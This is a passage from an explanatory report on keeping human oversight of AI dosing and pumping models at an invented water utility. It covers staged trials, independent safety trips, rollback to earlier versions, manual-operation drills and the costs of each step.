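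If Eastmoor takes water from a borehole at one plant and from a river at the others, a successful month-long trial at the borehole plant shows little about how the model will perform when heavy rain muddies the river. A 30-day trial also has only a 3% chance of revealing a fault that appears on one day in 1,000. Staging reduces the number of plants exposed to a fault, but the trips are still necessary.

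Engineers should also test the safeguards together, since the trading halts of 2015 showed that safeguards that are each reasonable can interfere with each other. For example, when a chlorine trip closes one plant's outlet, the pump model might respond to the falling tank level by running every other pump at full power. That could cause a low-pressure trip at a second plant.

### Going back to an earlier version

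If a new version malfunctions, Eastmoor needs to be able to return to one that worked. It should keep the old model with its settings, the software it runs on and a list of the sensors it needs. It also has to practise restoring them, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

Withdrawing the CrowdStrike file stopped more machines from crashing but didn't repair those that already had. Tully and colleagues explain that the repair required direct access to each computer and couldn't be done over the internet. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crashes began. Eastmoor should therefore make sure that staff at each plant can restore the old version without the vendor or a network connection.

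The pump model is a harder case because it runs on the vendor's computers, and the vendor may delete old versions. Eastmoor can ask the vendor to promise to keep the previous version available for, say, six months after each update. If the vendor refuses, Eastmoor can fall back on a fixed pumping timetable, which wastes some electricity but keeps the tanks full.

An earlier version of a model can stop being a good fallback as the plant changes. If Eastmoor replaces a flow meter or switches to a different water source, the old model may make worse decisions than the faulty new one. Each large change to a plant is a reason to test the fallback again.

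### Practising without the AI

The last step is to run the plants by hand while the models still work. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that Eastmoor's staff could lose skills they no longer use. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI outputs by other means, such as separate sensors or their own senses, and writing down what to do when the outputs are wrong.

Eastmoor could start with a drill at one plant on a weekday in spring, when demand is moderate. An operator would set the dose and the pumps for a shift while a supervisor watched the chlorine reading. The models would keep running but would not control the plant. Later drills could take place at night, in summer, and eventually without warning.

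The utility should record how long staff take to gain stable control and how far the chlorine strays from its target. If the tanks hold 12 hours of water and staff need three hours to take over, there is plenty of time. If they need ten, a burst pipe on the same day could leave part of the town without water. If drills also show that only two people can still work out a dose from a water sample, Eastmoor needs to train more before those two retire.

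Besides adding wage costs, these drills could give customers slightly worse water on drill days, because operators out of practice may dose less accurately than the model. Keeping the trips active and starting with one plant should limit that risk.

### What needs money and what needs a shutdown

Much of this work needs neither new equipment nor an interruption. The entries below are engineering judgements about the invented utility, not measured costs.

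| Step | New equipment | Interruption | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the AI and its suppliers | None | None | Staff time |
| Map what depends on it | None | None | Engineers' time |
| Set limits in the existing controller | None | Brief, one plant at a time | Programming and testing |
| Install independent trips | Analysers, logic and perhaps valves | One plant at a time | Equipment, installation and regular testing |
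| Log inputs and actions | Little | Usually none | Access to vendors' data |
| Reduce the models' authority | None | None | Operators' attention |
| Test changes at one plant | Test controllers | None if the tests go well | Slower updates |
| Keep an earlier version | A local copy and perhaps a computer | Brief, to practise restoring it | Contract terms |
| Practise manual operation | None | None if the drill goes well | Staff time and training |

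Eastmoor should reduce the dosing model's authority as soon as it discovers the shared analyser, before it finishes the rest of the list. The reduction costs nothing to start and can be undone, but it takes up operators' attention while it is in place.

The trips are the hardest to schedule because engineers have to cut into pipes or wiring to install them. Eastmoor can take one plant out of service in a season when the other two can meet demand, but a town with a single plant may have to install a trip during a planned maintenance stop or in the few hours its tanks can meet demand. The same trip therefore costs a smaller utility more.

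IEC notes a principle accepted in many countries: owners should keep reducing a risk until the cost is out of proportion to the benefit. Suppose an overdose would cost Eastmoor and its customers $2 million. A fully independent trip prevents 0.045 more accidents a year than an operator answering a separate alarm, which saves $90,000. If 5% of demands also disable the trip, it prevents only about 0.02 more, which saves about $40,000. On these figures, Eastmoor could justify spending up to about $50,000 a year to keep the trip independent.

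A real utility would have trouble filling in those numbers. There seem to be no public figures for the cost of adding this kind of oversight to AI in a running waterworks, or for how often dosing models go dangerously wrong. Prices for analysers and valves are easy to get, but vendors' charges for data access and old versions are usually private, and few utilities would know in advance how many days of training their staff need. Eastmoor could find out by adding the oversight at one plant first and recording the hours and invoices before setting a budget for the other two.
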